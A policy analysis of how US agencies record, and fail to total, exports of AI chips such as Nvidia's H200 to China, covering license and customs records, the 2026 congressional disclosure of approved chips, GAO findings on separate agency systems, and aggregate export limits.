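The January 2026 rule made H200s sold to China much easier to track, because case-by-case review is available only for exports from the United States. Applications to reexport the chips from elsewhere still face a presumption of denial. The law firm ArentFox Schiff concludes that chips made abroad must first be imported into the United States, at a duty of 25 percent. It suggests the duty may let the government collect its share of the sales despite a law against charging fees for license applications. A testing lab headquartered in the United States, with no financial stake in the consignee, must review each shipment before it leaves.

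In the invented example, the 400 chips would arrive from Taiwan and be recorded in an import entry with CBP. The lab would then produce its own record, and the exporter would file in AES under the license. An official could compare all three records. If the same chips had gone directly from Taiwan to another country, there would have been no US import entry or AES filing.

An export record may not identify the import that brought the goods into the country. Exporters must report the import entry number for foreign goods that were held in a bonded warehouse or a foreign trade zone, an area where companies can store goods before paying duty. For goods that entered the country for consumption, one sentence of the Census Bureau's regulations says the exporter "shall" report the number, and a later one says it "may" in "all other scenarios". If exporters leave it blank, officials would have to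 match imports to exports by date, quantity and description.

The recorded exporter and origin can also change as chips pass through the United States. When a customs broker or foreign company is the importer of record and the goods leave unchanged within 30 days, the exporter field must name the customs broker, so a search for Nvidia's exports could miss those chips. Goods that are only tested in the United States would probably keep their foreign origin, but chips that a US company builds into servers could count as domestic goods.

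This route also makes trends in the AES figures misleading. Any similar chips that Nvidia sent to China directly from Asia before 2026 would not appear in AES. A rise in the figures after January 2026 could therefore come partly from the new route, and officials would need Nvidia's sales records to tell how much came from higher sales.

### Records held by partner governments

Other governments could have records of the shipments that AES doesn't cover. Taiwan is the obvious place to start, since many of the chips are made there. Its customs declarations should show chips and servers leaving for other countries, whether or not they need a US license. The declarations might not include the ECCN, the TPP or a US license number. Customs agencies around the world use the same basic tariff system, but a tariff code alone may not distinguish an H200 from a less powerful processor.

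Malaysia has gone further with a rule specific to AI chips, which since July 2025 has required a permit to export, transship or transit high-performance chips of US origin. The permits could help trace chips leaving Malaysia, but they would not count those staying in its data centers. A separate plan could cover those. The Vanguard USA reports that in November 2026 the trade minister said data centers would have to disclose their imports of graphics processors and their power use. If the government collects model names and quantities, it could compare arrivals with departures and estimate how many chips remain.

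The Census Bureau lists Singapore, along with Hong Kong, the United Arab Emirates and the Netherlands, among the places through which US goods are often transshipped. Singapore's import and export declarations could help trace resales by showing where a distributor sent chips that AES lists as bound for Singapore. They would be less useful if a company in Singapore paid for chips that went straight from Taiwan to a third country, because those chips would never pass through Singapore's customs.

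Adding these records together would count some chips twice. The 400 hypothetical H200s would appear in Taiwan's data as exports to the United States and in AES as exports to China, for a total of 800. US officials also have no general right to see another country's customs declarations. Avellar and Grunewald warn that tracking chips owned by foreign companies may be impractical without formal agreements between governments. BIS could ask for the records in a particular investigation, but a regular count would need agreements to share the model, quantity and parties for each shipment.

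### Records left by each route

The table below assumes that every company complies with the rules in force since November 19, 2026. The last column lists records that could help officials but that the US government may not receive automatically.

| Route | Record at BIS | Record in AES | Other possible records |
|---|---|---|---|
| H200s from Taiwan through the United States to China | License and application | Filing with the license number | US import entry, lab review |
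| Eligible chips from the United States to China under NAC | Advance notice | Filing with BIS's confirmation number | Exporter's sales documents |
| Chips from the United States under ACA | No advance notice | Filing marked "ACA" | Exporter's sales documents |
| Chips from the United States to a Canadian user, with no license required | None | Usually none | Canadian import declaration |
| Chips from the United States to another country, with no license required | None | Filing with the ECCN | Buyer's import declaration |
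| Servers directly from Taiwan to a Malaysian company | License | None | Taiwanese export and Malaysian import declarations |
| Servers directly from Taiwan to a US company's data center in Malaysia | Monthly report | None | Taiwanese export and Malaysian import declarations |
| Chips resold from Singapore to a company in Indonesia | Reexport license | At most, the first shipment to Singapore | Singaporean and Indonesian customs declarations |
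| Chips sold to a new user within Malaysia | License, or a monthly report if the new user has US headquarters | At most, the first shipment to Malaysia | Seller's and buyer's records |
| Installed chips whose owner starts renting above the 12,000,000 TPP limit to Chinese companies | Authorization for the new use | At most, the original shipment | Data center's customer records |

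## What the 2026 disclosures on China counted

In 2026, officials, lawmakers and reporters gave figures for H200s sold to China that ranged from zero to almost 900,000, mostly because they were counting different things on different dates. H200s sold to China should be the easiest AI chips to count, because they follow the best-recorded of these routes, with a license, a US import entry, a lab review and an export filing.

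### From "none" to "very few"

At a House Foreign Affairs Committee hearing on February 24, 2026, Representative Sydney Kamlager-Dove asked David Peters, the Commerce Department's assistant secretary for export enforcement, how many H200s BIS had approved for sale. According to Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026), he answered that Nvidia had yet to sell any. Firstpost's *Shipments of Nvidia H200 AI chips to China remain stalled* (2026), a Reuters story about the same hearing, reported that China had not received any. Peters was asked about approvals and answered about sales, and the Reuters story reported his answer as a statement about deliveries.

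The next day Nvidia announced that it had a license to ship a small number of H200s, according to Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Gets US License for Small Amount of H200 Exports to China* (2026). Some chips may therefore have already been approved when Peters spoke, even though none had been sold. It was unclear whether Beijing would let the chips in, and Nvidia left China out of its data-center revenue forecast for the quarter.

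Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick testified in April that none of the chips had gone to China. Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia H200 Chip Exports to China Queried in Letter to Lutnick* (2026) reports that Senator Chris Coons wrote to him in early May for "clearer answers". Coons asked how many H200s BIS had licensed for China, how many more licenses were coming, and how many chips companies had shipped as of April 30. He gave Lutnick a week to reply.

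By mid-May, BIS had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy H200s, but none had received any, according to a Reuters report cited in Lokmat Times' *US clears H200 chip sales to 10 China firms*. The Next Web's *US clears H200 sales to 10 Chinese firms* reported a limit of 75,000 chips per buyer and a resulting maximum of 750,000 for Nvidia. This was a reasonable outside estimate of Nvidia's authorized quantity, but a total for China also had to include AMD, whose MI325X came under the same policy.

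Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told the committee on July 14 that "very few shipments against licenses for H200s and equivalents have taken place", according to the South China Morning Post. These were the first deliveries since the government had allowed the sales. The phrase "against licenses" excludes any chips that reached Chinese companies without a license. The authorized quantity was probably still growing. A day later, Li (2026) reported in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* that more buyers were getting licenses while deliveries stayed negligible.

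*H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) dates the first deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent to August, when China began issuing import licenses for the chips. Kessler's account and James's could both be right, because Kessler counted shipments to mainland China and Hong Kong under US licenses, and a chip can leave the United States well before Chinese customs clears it.

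James adds that each company's US allowance was up to 100,000 chips and that most of these had to stay outside the mainland. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) explains that the January rule offered case-by-case review only for end users located in China or Macau. Companies may have been able to satisfy both governments by keeping chips in Hong Kong, which BIS treats as part of China. Those chips would count as exports to China in a US total but might be missing from a Chinese one.

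### The list that Congress published

BIS had confidentially given Congress details of the applications. On November 19 the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted to publish them under a provision of the export control law that allows the release of such data when secrecy would harm the national interest. The tables date from May 11, 2026, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026), so the period that many headlines gave as "December 2025 through May 2026" includes only the first part of May.

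The Russian article *США разрешили отправить в Китай почти 900 тысяч ИИ-ускорителей Nvidia и AMD* (2026) gives the most complete breakdown of the applications. Companies had filed 54. BIS had approved 21, returned nine without action and denied one, and was still reviewing 23. The approvals covered 879,868 chips, and BIS marked the approved entries "Approved, not shipped".

The table below lists the individual approvals reported in EconoTimes, the Russian article and Mathur's *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China*. A dash means that none of them clearly names the supplier.

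| Buyer | Supplier | Chips authorized |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba Group | Nvidia | 75,000 |
| Beijing ByteDance Technology | Nvidia | 75,000 |
| Beijing Zitiao Network Technology (owned by ByteDance) | AMD | 75,000 |
| Tencent Technology | Nvidia | 75,000 |
| Oriental Power Holdings (owned by Tencent) | AMD | 75,000 |
| DiDi | AMD | 75,000 |
| DiDi | Nvidia | 24,780 |
| Kuaishou | – | 75,000 |
| Baidu | Nvidia | 43,000 |
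| Li Auto | – | 8,260 |
| Great Wall Motor | – | 4,800 |
| BYD | – | 4,000 |
| Other approvals | – | 270,028 |
| **Total** | | **879,868** |

The "other approvals" are the total minus the named entries. If each named entry is one license, the other approvals come from nine licenses. At least 225,000 of the chips are AMD's, so Nvidia had licenses for at most about 655,000, which is consistent with The Next Web's ceiling.

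The 75,000 limit seems to have applied to each license, or to each pairing of supplier and buyer, since ByteDance and Tencent each got 150,000 by buying from both suppliers. A search of the buyers' names for "Tencent" would return only half of Tencent's chips, because a subsidiary bought the rest. The subsidiary's name is uncertain, since EconoTimes calls it Oriental Power Holdings and Mathur calls it Orient Power Holdings Limited. Mathur also names a third supplier, Semsotai USA. If it is a reseller, its chips would have to be added to the total for the company that made them.

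### What "3.4 million requested" includes

Stacy Rasgon, an analyst at Bernstein, told CNBC that BIS had approved about one chip in four, so it was not approving everything. Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026) reports his remarks and those of Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, who said BIS seemed to approve licenses "with little scrutiny". The ratio is a poor guide to how strict the agency was, because by May 11 BIS had denied only one of the 54 applications and 23 were still pending. Later approvals would have raised the share without any change in policy.

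The requests also included chips for sites outside China. The five applications for ByteDance, TikTok and Alibaba Cloud sites in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand covered more than 1.1 million chips, and BIS returned all five without action. If the committee's 3.4 million includes them, companies asked to send about 2.3 million chips to China itself, and BIS approved about 38 percent of those. Goel's *Trump admin cleared over 879k AI chip sales to Chinese firms* notes that the published applications also included Tesla's operations in Shanghai. A total that includes both an American company's Shanghai operations and a Chinese company's Malaysian unit mixes a count by location with a count by headquarters.

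Requests can also overlap. Eastland and Ford report in *US approved AI chip sales for China firms, including Tencent, Alibaba* that Alibaba secured 75,000 of the roughly 950,000 chips it requested. One of its unsuccessful applications was for 610,000. If any of the others was a resubmission of one that BIS had returned, the 950,000 counts some chips twice. There is no way to tell without the control numbers that link resubmissions.

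### Authorizations read as shipments

Four of the approved buyers, Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and BYD, are on the Defense Department's 2026 list of companies it believes work with the Chinese military. Together they got licenses for 272,000 chips, 31 percent of the total. Chris McGuire, a former US official, called it "astonishing" that such companies had received over 30 percent of the AI chips sent to China. Inquisitr notes that the records show approvals and that the number shipped was unclear. McGuire's percentage is right for approved chips, but the share of delivered chips could be much higher or lower, depending on which buyers took delivery.

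Eastland and Ford report that the Pentagon added Alibaba, Baidu and BYD in February, withdrew that version of the list, and included them again in June. Of the four, only Tencent was formally on the list when BIS approved the licenses, and its 150,000 chips are 17 percent of the total. The percentage based on current listings is useful for judging where the chips might end up, and the one based on listings at approval is useful for judging what BIS knew when it decided. To calculate both, officials need a record of each buyer's status on the day of approval as well as its status now.

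Some of the confusion comes from wording. The Straits Times' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips* (2026) carried the Reuters phrase "approved shipments", which a hurried reader can take to mean chips that had already left. *США разрешили отправить в Китай почти 900 тысяч ИИ-ускорителей Nvidia и AMD*, published on November 20, contains the opposite mistake. The rest of its headline states that not one accelerator had reached its recipient, which was the status in BIS's tables on May 11 but was wrong by November.

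BIS has objected before to using license data to measure exports. In October 2021, the same committee published a list of licenses, covering six months, for suppliers of Huawei and SMIC, two Chinese companies on a US trade blacklist. It contained 301 licenses worth almost $103 billion. BIS responded that the licenses alone were not enough to draw conclusions about exports, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Huawei and SMIC Scored Billions in U.S. Licenses, Lawmakers Say*. The Commerce Department added that companies use only around half of all licenses, according to Up News Info's *Huawei, SMIC suppliers received billions worth of licenses for U.S. goods*.

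In 2023 the committee published figures showing that in the first quarter of 2022 the US approved 192 of the 242 license applications it decided for exports to blacklisted Chinese firms. The approved licenses were worth over $23 billion. Al Arabiya's *US approved 192 licenses for exports to blacklisted Chinese firms early 2022* (2023) includes BIS's reply that exporters do not fully use a substantial number of their licenses.

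The 2026 tables were an improvement because they counted chips and gave a shipment status, although the status was six months old when the public saw it. The earlier rule of thumb that half of licenses are used can't fill in the missing six months, because it is about the number of licenses, and a company that ships one chip out of 75,000 has used its license. There is also little reason to think H200 licenses resemble the average license, since most exporters don't depend on a foreign government that is still deciding whether to allow the goods in.

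### What happened after May

Evidence from outside the published tables helps estimate how many chips were shipped. Goel reports that several large Chinese internet companies each obtained about 10,000 H200s, which would total 30,000 to 50,000 chips if "several" means three to five. For a company licensed to buy up to 75,000 chips from Nvidia, 10,000 would be about 13 percent of its limit.

The other evidence is Nvidia's revenue. Eastland and Ford report that H200 sales to China were less than 1 percent of Nvidia's data-center revenue in the quarter when China first allowed them, which fits Kessler's "very few". In the three months to October they reached $2.4 billion, or 2.2 percent. At an assumed price of $20,000 to $40,000 a chip, that would be 60,000 to 120,000 chips. Inquisitr attributes the revenue to the H200 "and related chip sales", so some of it may have come from other products.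 Even 120,000 chips would be less than a seventh of the authorized quantity.

These estimates exclude AMD. They also depend on when Nvidia recorded the revenue, which may not be when the chips left the United States. Even so, they make clear that Nvidia shipped many thousands of chips to China, but not 655,000.

On November 17, Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, told investors that the company had stopped all H200 shipments to China, including licensed ones. Nvidia told the Washington Examiner that the "limited shipments" it had made were legal. The halt stops Nvidia's shipped total from growing but doesn't cancel the licenses, so Nvidia could resume shipping under any that remain valid.

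### Chips that needed no license

The committee's tables can include only chips for which a company applied for a license, and some sales to Chinese companies did not require one. In May 2025, BIS announced that it would rescind the AI Diffusion Rule, which it never enforced. Chinese firms could then buy high-end AI components without a license for more than a year, according to the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank (FDD, 2026). FDD says the Commerce Department acknowledged this in May 2026. The gap mattered most for Chinese firms' foreign subsidiaries, because H200s going to China itself needed a license throughout. It lasted until May 31, 2026, when BIS issued guidance on Chinese companies' facilities abroad.

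The 879,868 total leaves out these chips, and counting more licenses would not add them. The five Southeast Asian applications, for 1.1 million chips, show that Chinese companies wanted very large numbers abroad, but not how many they bought. The applications are also hard to interpret. Nvidia filed them when, by Commerce's later account, Chinese firms could buy without a license. The Russian article links their return to American fears that companies would use such sites to get around the controls. If officials instead returned any of them because they thought no license was necessary, Nvidia could have gone ahead with the sale. In both cases, the application would be listed as "returned without action".

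Nvidia's accounts provide another clue, though a weak one. Inquisitr reports that customers in China and Hong Kong accounted for about 9.5 percent of the company's revenue. If that figure is for the same quarter as the $2.4 billion in H200 sales, it comes to more than $10 billion, over four times as much. The rest could include gaming graphics cards and other uncontrolled products, as well as AI chips that Chinese customers bought for data centers abroad. No one can work out how much of each it includes without a breakdown by product and delivery address.

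The November 2026 rule closes most of this gap for new sales. However, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security, the new license requirement for data centers that serve Chinese companies does not apply to commercial recommender systems, such as those that online retailers and social media companies use. Alibaba and ByteDance run such systems, so a count of licenses may miss computing power that a foreign data center supplies to them for this purpose, even if it is well above the 12,000,000 TPP limit.

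### What BIS could add up on request

The May tables show that BIS could total the chips requested and authorized for one country, by buyer and supplier. With 54 applications, staff could have done this by hand. Doing the same for every AI chip license since 2022 would involve far more records, including licenses that count servers instead of chips and replacement licenses that repeat the quantity from an earlier one.

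BIS could probably also have totaled the licensed shipments. Licensed H200s go to China by way of the United States, so each shipment should have an AES filing with a license number. An analyst could search the filings for the 21 licenses and any that BIS issued after May 11, check whether each exporter had entered chips or servers, and sum the quantities. Kessler's phrase "shipments against licenses" suggests that officials had looked at such data by July, although his public answer was descriptive and gave no number.

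The same search would not produce a total for Chinese companies worldwide. For that, officials would need a list of the companies' foreign subsidiaries and the date each came under Chinese ownership. They could then search AES for those names and ask Nvidia, AMD and the server builders for records of sales that bypassed the United States. If a distributor handled a sale, those records might not show who bought the chips from it, and officials would have to ask the distributor.

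## Why separate agency systems do not produce a total

The records needed for a running total are in systems that the agencies built for other purposes. GAO has documented some of the obstacles in detail. Others are inferred from the wording of laws, or from what happened when auditors tried to add up US arms exports.

### The single system promised in 2010

The government once planned to put export licensing on one computer system. President Obama ordered a review of export controls in August 2009, and the White House's *Fact Sheet on the President's Export Control ReformInitiative* described the existing system as "rooted in the Cold War era". In April 2010 Defense Secretary Robert Gates proposed four changes, which the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Initiative* lists as a single licensing agency, a unified control list, a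 single agency to coordinate enforcement, and a single integrated information technology system.

GAO described the plans for a shared computer system in a November 2010 letter to two senators. Defense and State officials expected USXPORTS to become the single system, and Defense had signed separate agreements with State and Commerce to adopt it. Exporters would use one form to apply for licenses from Commerce, State and Treasury (which licenses exports to embargoed countries). The plan put the shared system in its early phases, which did not require an act of Congress, as creating a single licensing agency would have.

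GAO's *Defense Exports* (2010) described a long-term goal of a system that could follow an export from the license application until the goods left a US port. For chips that pass through the United States, that would have put the authorized and shipped quantities in one place. But GAO found that the plan had no specific step to bring in the enforcement agencies, including CBP, which runs AES with the Census Bureau.

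State moved to USXPORTS in July 2013. The White House's *Fact Sheet Announcing Revised U.S. Export Control System* (2013) said Commerce would start using it in early 2014, which would have put the three largest licensing departments on one system. More than eleven years later, GAO found that Commerce's BIS was still using CUESS.

Commerce signed an agreement to adopt USXPORTS, and the White House announced a date, which supports Defense officials' remark that the system was meant for every agency. Nobody has publicly explained why Commerce stopped partway. CUESS has "USXPORTS" in its full name, so BIS may have taken over some of the Defense software and kept a separate database, but that is a guess.

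Commerce, State and Defense have also launched a shared website, USXPORTS.gov. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Unified Portal Launched for Defense Export License Applications* describes it as a portal for reaching license applications, with a public search for the status of commercial arms sales. The portal helps exporters find the right system, but it does not require the agencies to agree on which database is authoritative.

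BIS sometimes changes a license after the review, so two officials using different systems could get different totals for the same country even if both add correctly. BIS can still count its own licenses without a common system, because they are all in CUESS.

### Classified systems and limited access

GAO's 2025 report lists four systems that BIS uses to process applications or share information about them. The table shows how much access the reviewing departments (Defense, Energy and State) have to each.

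| System | What it contains | Classified | Access for reviewing departments |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUESS | BIS's own processing of applications | No | Only at times, such as during the pandemic and long USXPORTS outages |
| USXPORTS | Referred applications and the departments' recommendations | Yes | Yes |
| BIS's SharePoint site | Reports and documents since 2016 that may bear on a transaction | Yes | On request, if BIS approves |
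| Email before interagency meetings | Information about disputed applications | Yes | Yes |

The SharePoint site matters most for knowing who the buyers are, because BIS stores its Bona Fides Information Reports there. These reports assess the risk that a foreign company will misuse controlled goods or divert them to someone else. Defense and Energy officials told GAO that only a limited number of their staff could open the site, and that getting access for more people took time. BIS does not upload the reports to USXPORTS. Energy officials said they therefore didn't always know a report existed and might not know to look for one.

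Suppose BIS concluded in a report that a Singapore distributor was buying chips for a Chinese company. An official without access to the report would count the distributor's chips under Singapore, while one who had read it might count them under the Chinese company. This difference in counting is an inference, because GAO studied how agencies review individual applications, not how they calculate totals. It follows fairly directly, though, since any total by company depends on knowing which companies to group together.

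BIS acknowledged to GAO that no single system held everything the reviewers said they needed. It suggested changing CUESS so that documents BIS uploads there could pass into USXPORTS, and creating a dedicated portal for classified information that all reviewers could use. BIS had requested $3.5 million for 2025 to begin a broader modernization of its computer systems. Congress instead funded the rest of that year through a continuing resolution that kept BIS at its 2024 funding levels, so BIS probably did not have the money for the modernization unless it took it from something else.

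Responsibility for the improvements is also divided. BIS officials told GAO that adding information-sharing features to USXPORTS would be up to Defense. BIS could change how CUESS sends documents, but Defense might have to change USXPORTS before reviewers could use them.

GAO recommended that the Secretary of Commerce make sure BIS works with Defense, Energy and State to give them access to all relevant information on each application. It based this partly on federal internal control standards and partly on the Export Control Reform Act, which says the system must allow "seamless access to and sharing of export control information" among the relevant agencies. That phrase is in the act's statement of policy and sets no deadline or procedure. As with the recommendation on license conditions, Commerce agreed and then told GAO that it did not plan to respond further. GAO still listed the recommendation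 as open in April 2026, though BIS may have improved access without telling GAO.

GAO has documented this obstacle better than the others, but it may hinder a total less than it first appears to. CUESS, which is unclassified, holds the quantities, ECCNs and named buyers, and BIS can also read the filings in AES. BIS could therefore add up authorized and shipped chips without opening a classified system. Classified information would mainly change which company or country officials assign the chips to. Other departments face a higher barrier because they usually can't see CUESS and would have to rely on USXPORTS or ask BIS.

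### What confidentiality law prevents

The main rule that keeps companies' license data confidential, 50 U.S.C. 4820(h), limits disclosure to the public rather than sharing between agencies. It requires the government to withhold from the public any information it obtains in connection with a license application, including the application, the license itself, BIS's determinations and anything found in an investigation. The Secretary of Commerce can release the information after determining that this is in the national interest.

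Under a separate law, 13 U.S.C. 301(g), export declarations filed in AES are exempt from public disclosure unless the Secretary of Commerce determines that the exemption would be contrary to the national interest. The Census Bureau's regulation, 15 CFR 30.60, makes the filings confidential but allows federal agencies to use them for official purposes, including export control. The Secretary can therefore release both sets of data needed for a total, the chips authorized and the chips shipped.

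Commerce has defended this confidentiality in court. A court opinion on Justia, a legal database, concerns Commerce's refusal to give a man named Lessner the names of license holders under an earlier export control law. Commerce argued that companies had provided the information under assurances of confidentiality, and that competitors could combine the names with other available information to learn something commercially valuable. The same concern could apply to totals for AI chips. If Nvidia and AMD were the only suppliers to a country, each could subtract its own sales from a published total to find the other's.

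The rules for sharing export control information are much looser inside the government. The U.S. Code requires federal export control officials to give information relevant to enforcement to each agency with enforcement responsibilities, unless sharing it would compromise intelligence or law enforcement sources. It also directs the President to ensure that those agencies exchange the licensing information they need. Agencies without enforcement authority can receive the information case by case. An official who wanted a total for policymaking rather than enforcement might have to rely on this case-by-case sharing.

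The duty to share excludes information covered by section 9 of title 13, the Census Bureau's general confidentiality rule, and this exception could affect shipment data. It probably doesn't block access to AES, though, because export filings have their own provision and agencies already use them for export control. GAO noted in 2010 that State was already receiving AES data for its reports on arms exports.

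The Department of Justice's *Disclosure of Information Collected Under the Export Administration Act* similarly concluded that the earlier law's confidentiality clause kept certain trade information from the public but was not intended to keep it from other federal agencies. This conclusion probably still holds because the current law, though different in some respects, is more explicit about sharing between agencies.

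Confidentiality therefore explains why outside researchers can't calculate the total themselves. It is a poor explanation for why agencies might not have done so.

### Records that count different things

CUESS organizes its records by application and license, while AES organizes them by shipment. A company can appear under a different name in each system, and one system may count chips where the other counts servers. GAO's two 2010 reviews of arms exports show the problems that can arise from adding up records like these.

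The United States sells arms to foreign governments in two main ways. In a foreign military sale, the Defense Department buys the equipment and resells it. In a direct commercial sale, a US company sells it under a State Department license. In *Persian Gulf* (2010), GAO tried to total the value of the arms that the United States had authorized for six Gulf governments from fiscal year 2005 through 2009.

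State's database showed $21 billion in licenses for commercial sales. GAO found that at least $6 billion of this was for US military units based in the region, including $1.4 billion of radar equipment for the US Navy in Bahrain. The database recorded each license's destination but could not sort licenses by end user. State officials offered to check by hand, but with more than 84,000 licenses to search, they could not guarantee finding every license for a US government user.

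The remaining $15 billion included some equipment twice. In 2008 State authorized a $47 million arms agreement with Bahrain and then a $43 million license for aircraft parts that the agreement already covered. Adding them gives $90 million, almost double the correct figure. A $614 million agreement with Qatar included two C-17 transport aircraft, and State licensed the export of C-17s separately for $460 million. Adding these gives $1.07 billion, which is 75 percent too high. GAO concluded that it could not determine the total.

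It did not have this problem with foreign military sales, which came to about $22 billion for the same countries and years. This is probably because each of those sales results in one signed agreement between the two governments, and one Defense agency administers the program. Licenses for commercial sales can overlap, and a company may never use them.

State's reports to Congress had included these licenses for years. They complied with the law, which required the value of everything State authorized for each country. State first mentioned in its 2008 report that the figures included US government users, but didn't say how large that share was. The database could produce a total on demand, but the total didn't measure what most readers would have thought it did.

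AI chip licenses could cause the same errors. An American cloud company's data center in Malaysia is much like the Navy's radar in Bahrain, since it would raise Malaysia's total without giving Malaysian companies any chips. A replacement license that repeats the original quantity would resemble the agreement with Bahrain. GAO examined State's arms licenses, not BIS's system, so its findings don't prove that CUESS has these faults, but BIS's rules on replacement licenses and reexports make them possible.

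GAO later closed its recommendations to State as implemented. State left licenses for US government users out of its fiscal year 2013 report, but it is less clear whether it fixed the double counting. GAO had recommended that State's database be able to separate overlapping license values, yet its explanation for closing that recommendation mentions only the removal of US government users. Elsewhere, GAO notes that USXPORTS lets State's licensing officers link amendments to earlier authorizations. Officers could use those links to correct a total, but linking alone does not subtract the overlapping values.

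The other review, *Defense Exports*, covered arms exports to all countries and found different problems. State, Defense and the Census Bureau had each designed their systems for their own work, and officials told GAO that the systems were not designed to fit together. Defense put explosives, bombs, training equipment and guidance equipment in a single "bomb" category, while State had a separate category for each. The same country code could refer to different countries in different databases. AES recorded shipments to the United Nations under the country where they arrived.

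GAO still produced a total by creating a common set of categories and matching the countries by hand. It found that the United States had exported about $101 billion of arms from 2005 through 2009, about 60 percent of it through commercial sales. The audit took from February to September 2010. The result was good enough to show broad patterns, but GAO said the remaining differences prevented more detailed analysis.

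For chips, one of these mismatches has become smaller. In December 2006, GAO reported that CBP tracked the quantity and value of shipments under State's licenses but not under Commerce's. In its November 2010 letter, GAO still listed this as unaddressed. AES began deducting shipments from BIS licenses in July 2016, but the balance BIS described is in dollars rather than number of chips.

### Who has to calculate a total

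After reviewing arms exports, GAO recommended that State give Congress one consolidated report covering both kinds of sale. State declined, saying that Congress hadn't requested any change to its reports and that a new format wasn't worth the resources. GAO had also pointed out that State did not collect the value of military services, such as training, that companies provided under its licenses. State officials replied that they had no operational need for the information, that collecting it could burden exporters, and that no congressional committee had complained about its absence. The 2010 reform did not change this, because it proposed a single licensing system but nothing specific on reporting export data.

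State could have combined the data, since GAO had just done it, but no law clearly required a total and nobody in Congress had asked for one. Something similar might happen with AI chips.

Congress has since passed a law, signed by President Trump, that requires BIS to report annually on license applications involving companies on its Entity List or Military End User List, according to Mondaq's *Department of Commerce Required to Annually Report Export Licensing Information to Congress*. For each application, BIS must report the applicant, the item and its ECCN, the end user and its location, an estimated value, the decision and the submission date, according to the copy of the law on CustomsMobile. It must also provide aggregate statistics. *United States Code · Title 50* exempts the reports from public disclosure except for the aggregate statistics, so Congress evidently thought that BIS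 could publish totals without exposing individual companies.

These reports would still not give a total for AI chips. They cover only parties on the two lists, and the required details include a value but not a quantity. Being on the Defense Department's separate list of Chinese military companies, which includes Tencent, would not bring a company's licenses into the reports. The reports would also leave out shipments, except for what BIS learns about them through end-use checks, which the reports must cover.

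A 2026 amendment published by the House Rules Committee would add a quarterly report on license processing and require Commerce to notify applicants who have waited more than 120 days for a decision. Those provisions concern how quickly BIS handles applications, which does not indicate how many chips it has authorized.

BIS could make companies report more, but the U.S. Code requires it to keep the reporting burden as low as effective enforcement and useful trade statistics allow. BIS could probably justify requiring companies to state the number of chips in each server, because enforcing a license's quantity limit depends on that number.

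The lack of a duty to calculate a running total is harder to establish than the other obstacles, because no document would record it. A classified order could require a total, or BIS staff could keep one for their own use. The laws and reports described here show only that the requirement is missing from several places where one would expect it, including the annual report to Congress. Past practice offers some evidence. In 2006 Commerce officials told GAO that they periodically used portions of the export data for enforcement, but not to evaluate how well the control system worked. By 2010, according to GAO, they had started reviewing the data to see whether exporters were complying.

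### Can BIS produce a count when someone asks?

There is a good case that the lack of a running total matters little. BIS has already given Congress a count for China, and neither confidentiality law prevents it from combining its license records with the shipment filings. If officials can get a total whenever they need one, a permanent register might add cost but little benefit.

Federal law requires BIS to give licensing information to a congressional committee with jurisdiction if its chair or ranking minority member asks. The law does not authorize BIS to withhold the information from GAO, although GAO's staff can disclose confidential data only to Congress. Other members of Congress have no right to the information under this provision, so BIS might not answer an ordinary senator's letter.

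Agencies have also fixed their records after criticism. When GAO examined Treasury's licenses for exports to Iran in 2010, Treasury was recording its decisions in two paper-based systems that could not be searched for licenses to export goods there. It had been unable to answer requests for complete information consistently and on time. GAO's *Iran Sanctions* (2010) recommended that Treasury develop the ability to do so, and by 2012 Treasury had adopted an electronic system that included all its licenses. Treasury's job was easier than BIS's would be, because one agency held all the records and GAO was asking about licenses, not shipments.

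The case for counting on request is strongest for questions like the committee's, about one country, one recent policy and a few dozen applications. It weakens as the question gets broader. Staff counting every AI chip license since 2022 would have to decide how to treat replacement licenses and servers, and which companies to group together. If they recorded none of those decisions, staff answering the next request would have to make them again, and might choose differently.

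Speed is another limitation. A count that takes months to prepare can help a committee decide whether BIS approved too many licenses, but it is much less useful to a licensing officer deciding this week whether another 75,000 chips would take a buyer over a limit.

The Gulf figures are the best reason for caution about totals that agencies produce on request. The State Department reported to Congress in the form the law required, but its totals still included equipment for the US military. Similarly, if a committee asked BIS for "chips approved for China", it could receive an accurate answer that left out chips for Chinese companies' data centers in Malaysia, unless it asked for those too.

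## Rules that depend on a running total

Some limits on AI chip exports apply to the sum of many sales, so BIS can't enforce them by looking at one application at a time. The table lists the main limits of this kind since January 2025.

| Limit | What officials must add up | Period | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 790 million TPP per country | Chips from all sellers to one country | 2025 through 2027 | Never enforced; BIS rescinded it in November 2026 |
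| 26.9 million TPP per consignee | Chips one recipient gets without a license | One year | Never enforced; BIS rescinded it in November 2026 |
| 50 percent of US shipments | One product's shipments to China and Macau, and its shipments for US use | Up to the present | In force since January 2026 |
| 35,000 GB300 equivalents each for G42 and Humain | Chips sent to each company | From the authorization onward | Authorized in November 2025 |
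| 12 million TPP of remote access | Computing power that linked data centers provide to companies from Macau or arms-embargoed countries | At any one time | In force since November 19, 2026 |

### The caps in the AI Diffusion Rule

The AI Diffusion Rule, which the Bureau of Industry and Security published in January 2025, came closest of any rule to requiring a total for every country. It would have capped most countries at 790 million TPP from 2025 through 2027. The number of chips allowed under a cap depends on the chip model, so the table uses the TPP figures in National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) to show roughly how many fit under each limit.

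| Chip | TPP per chip | Under 12 million | Under 26.9 million | Under 790 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H200 | 15,832 | 757 | 1,699 | 49,900 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 573 | 1,285 | 37,800 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 333 | 747 | 21,900 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 222 | 498 | 14,600 |

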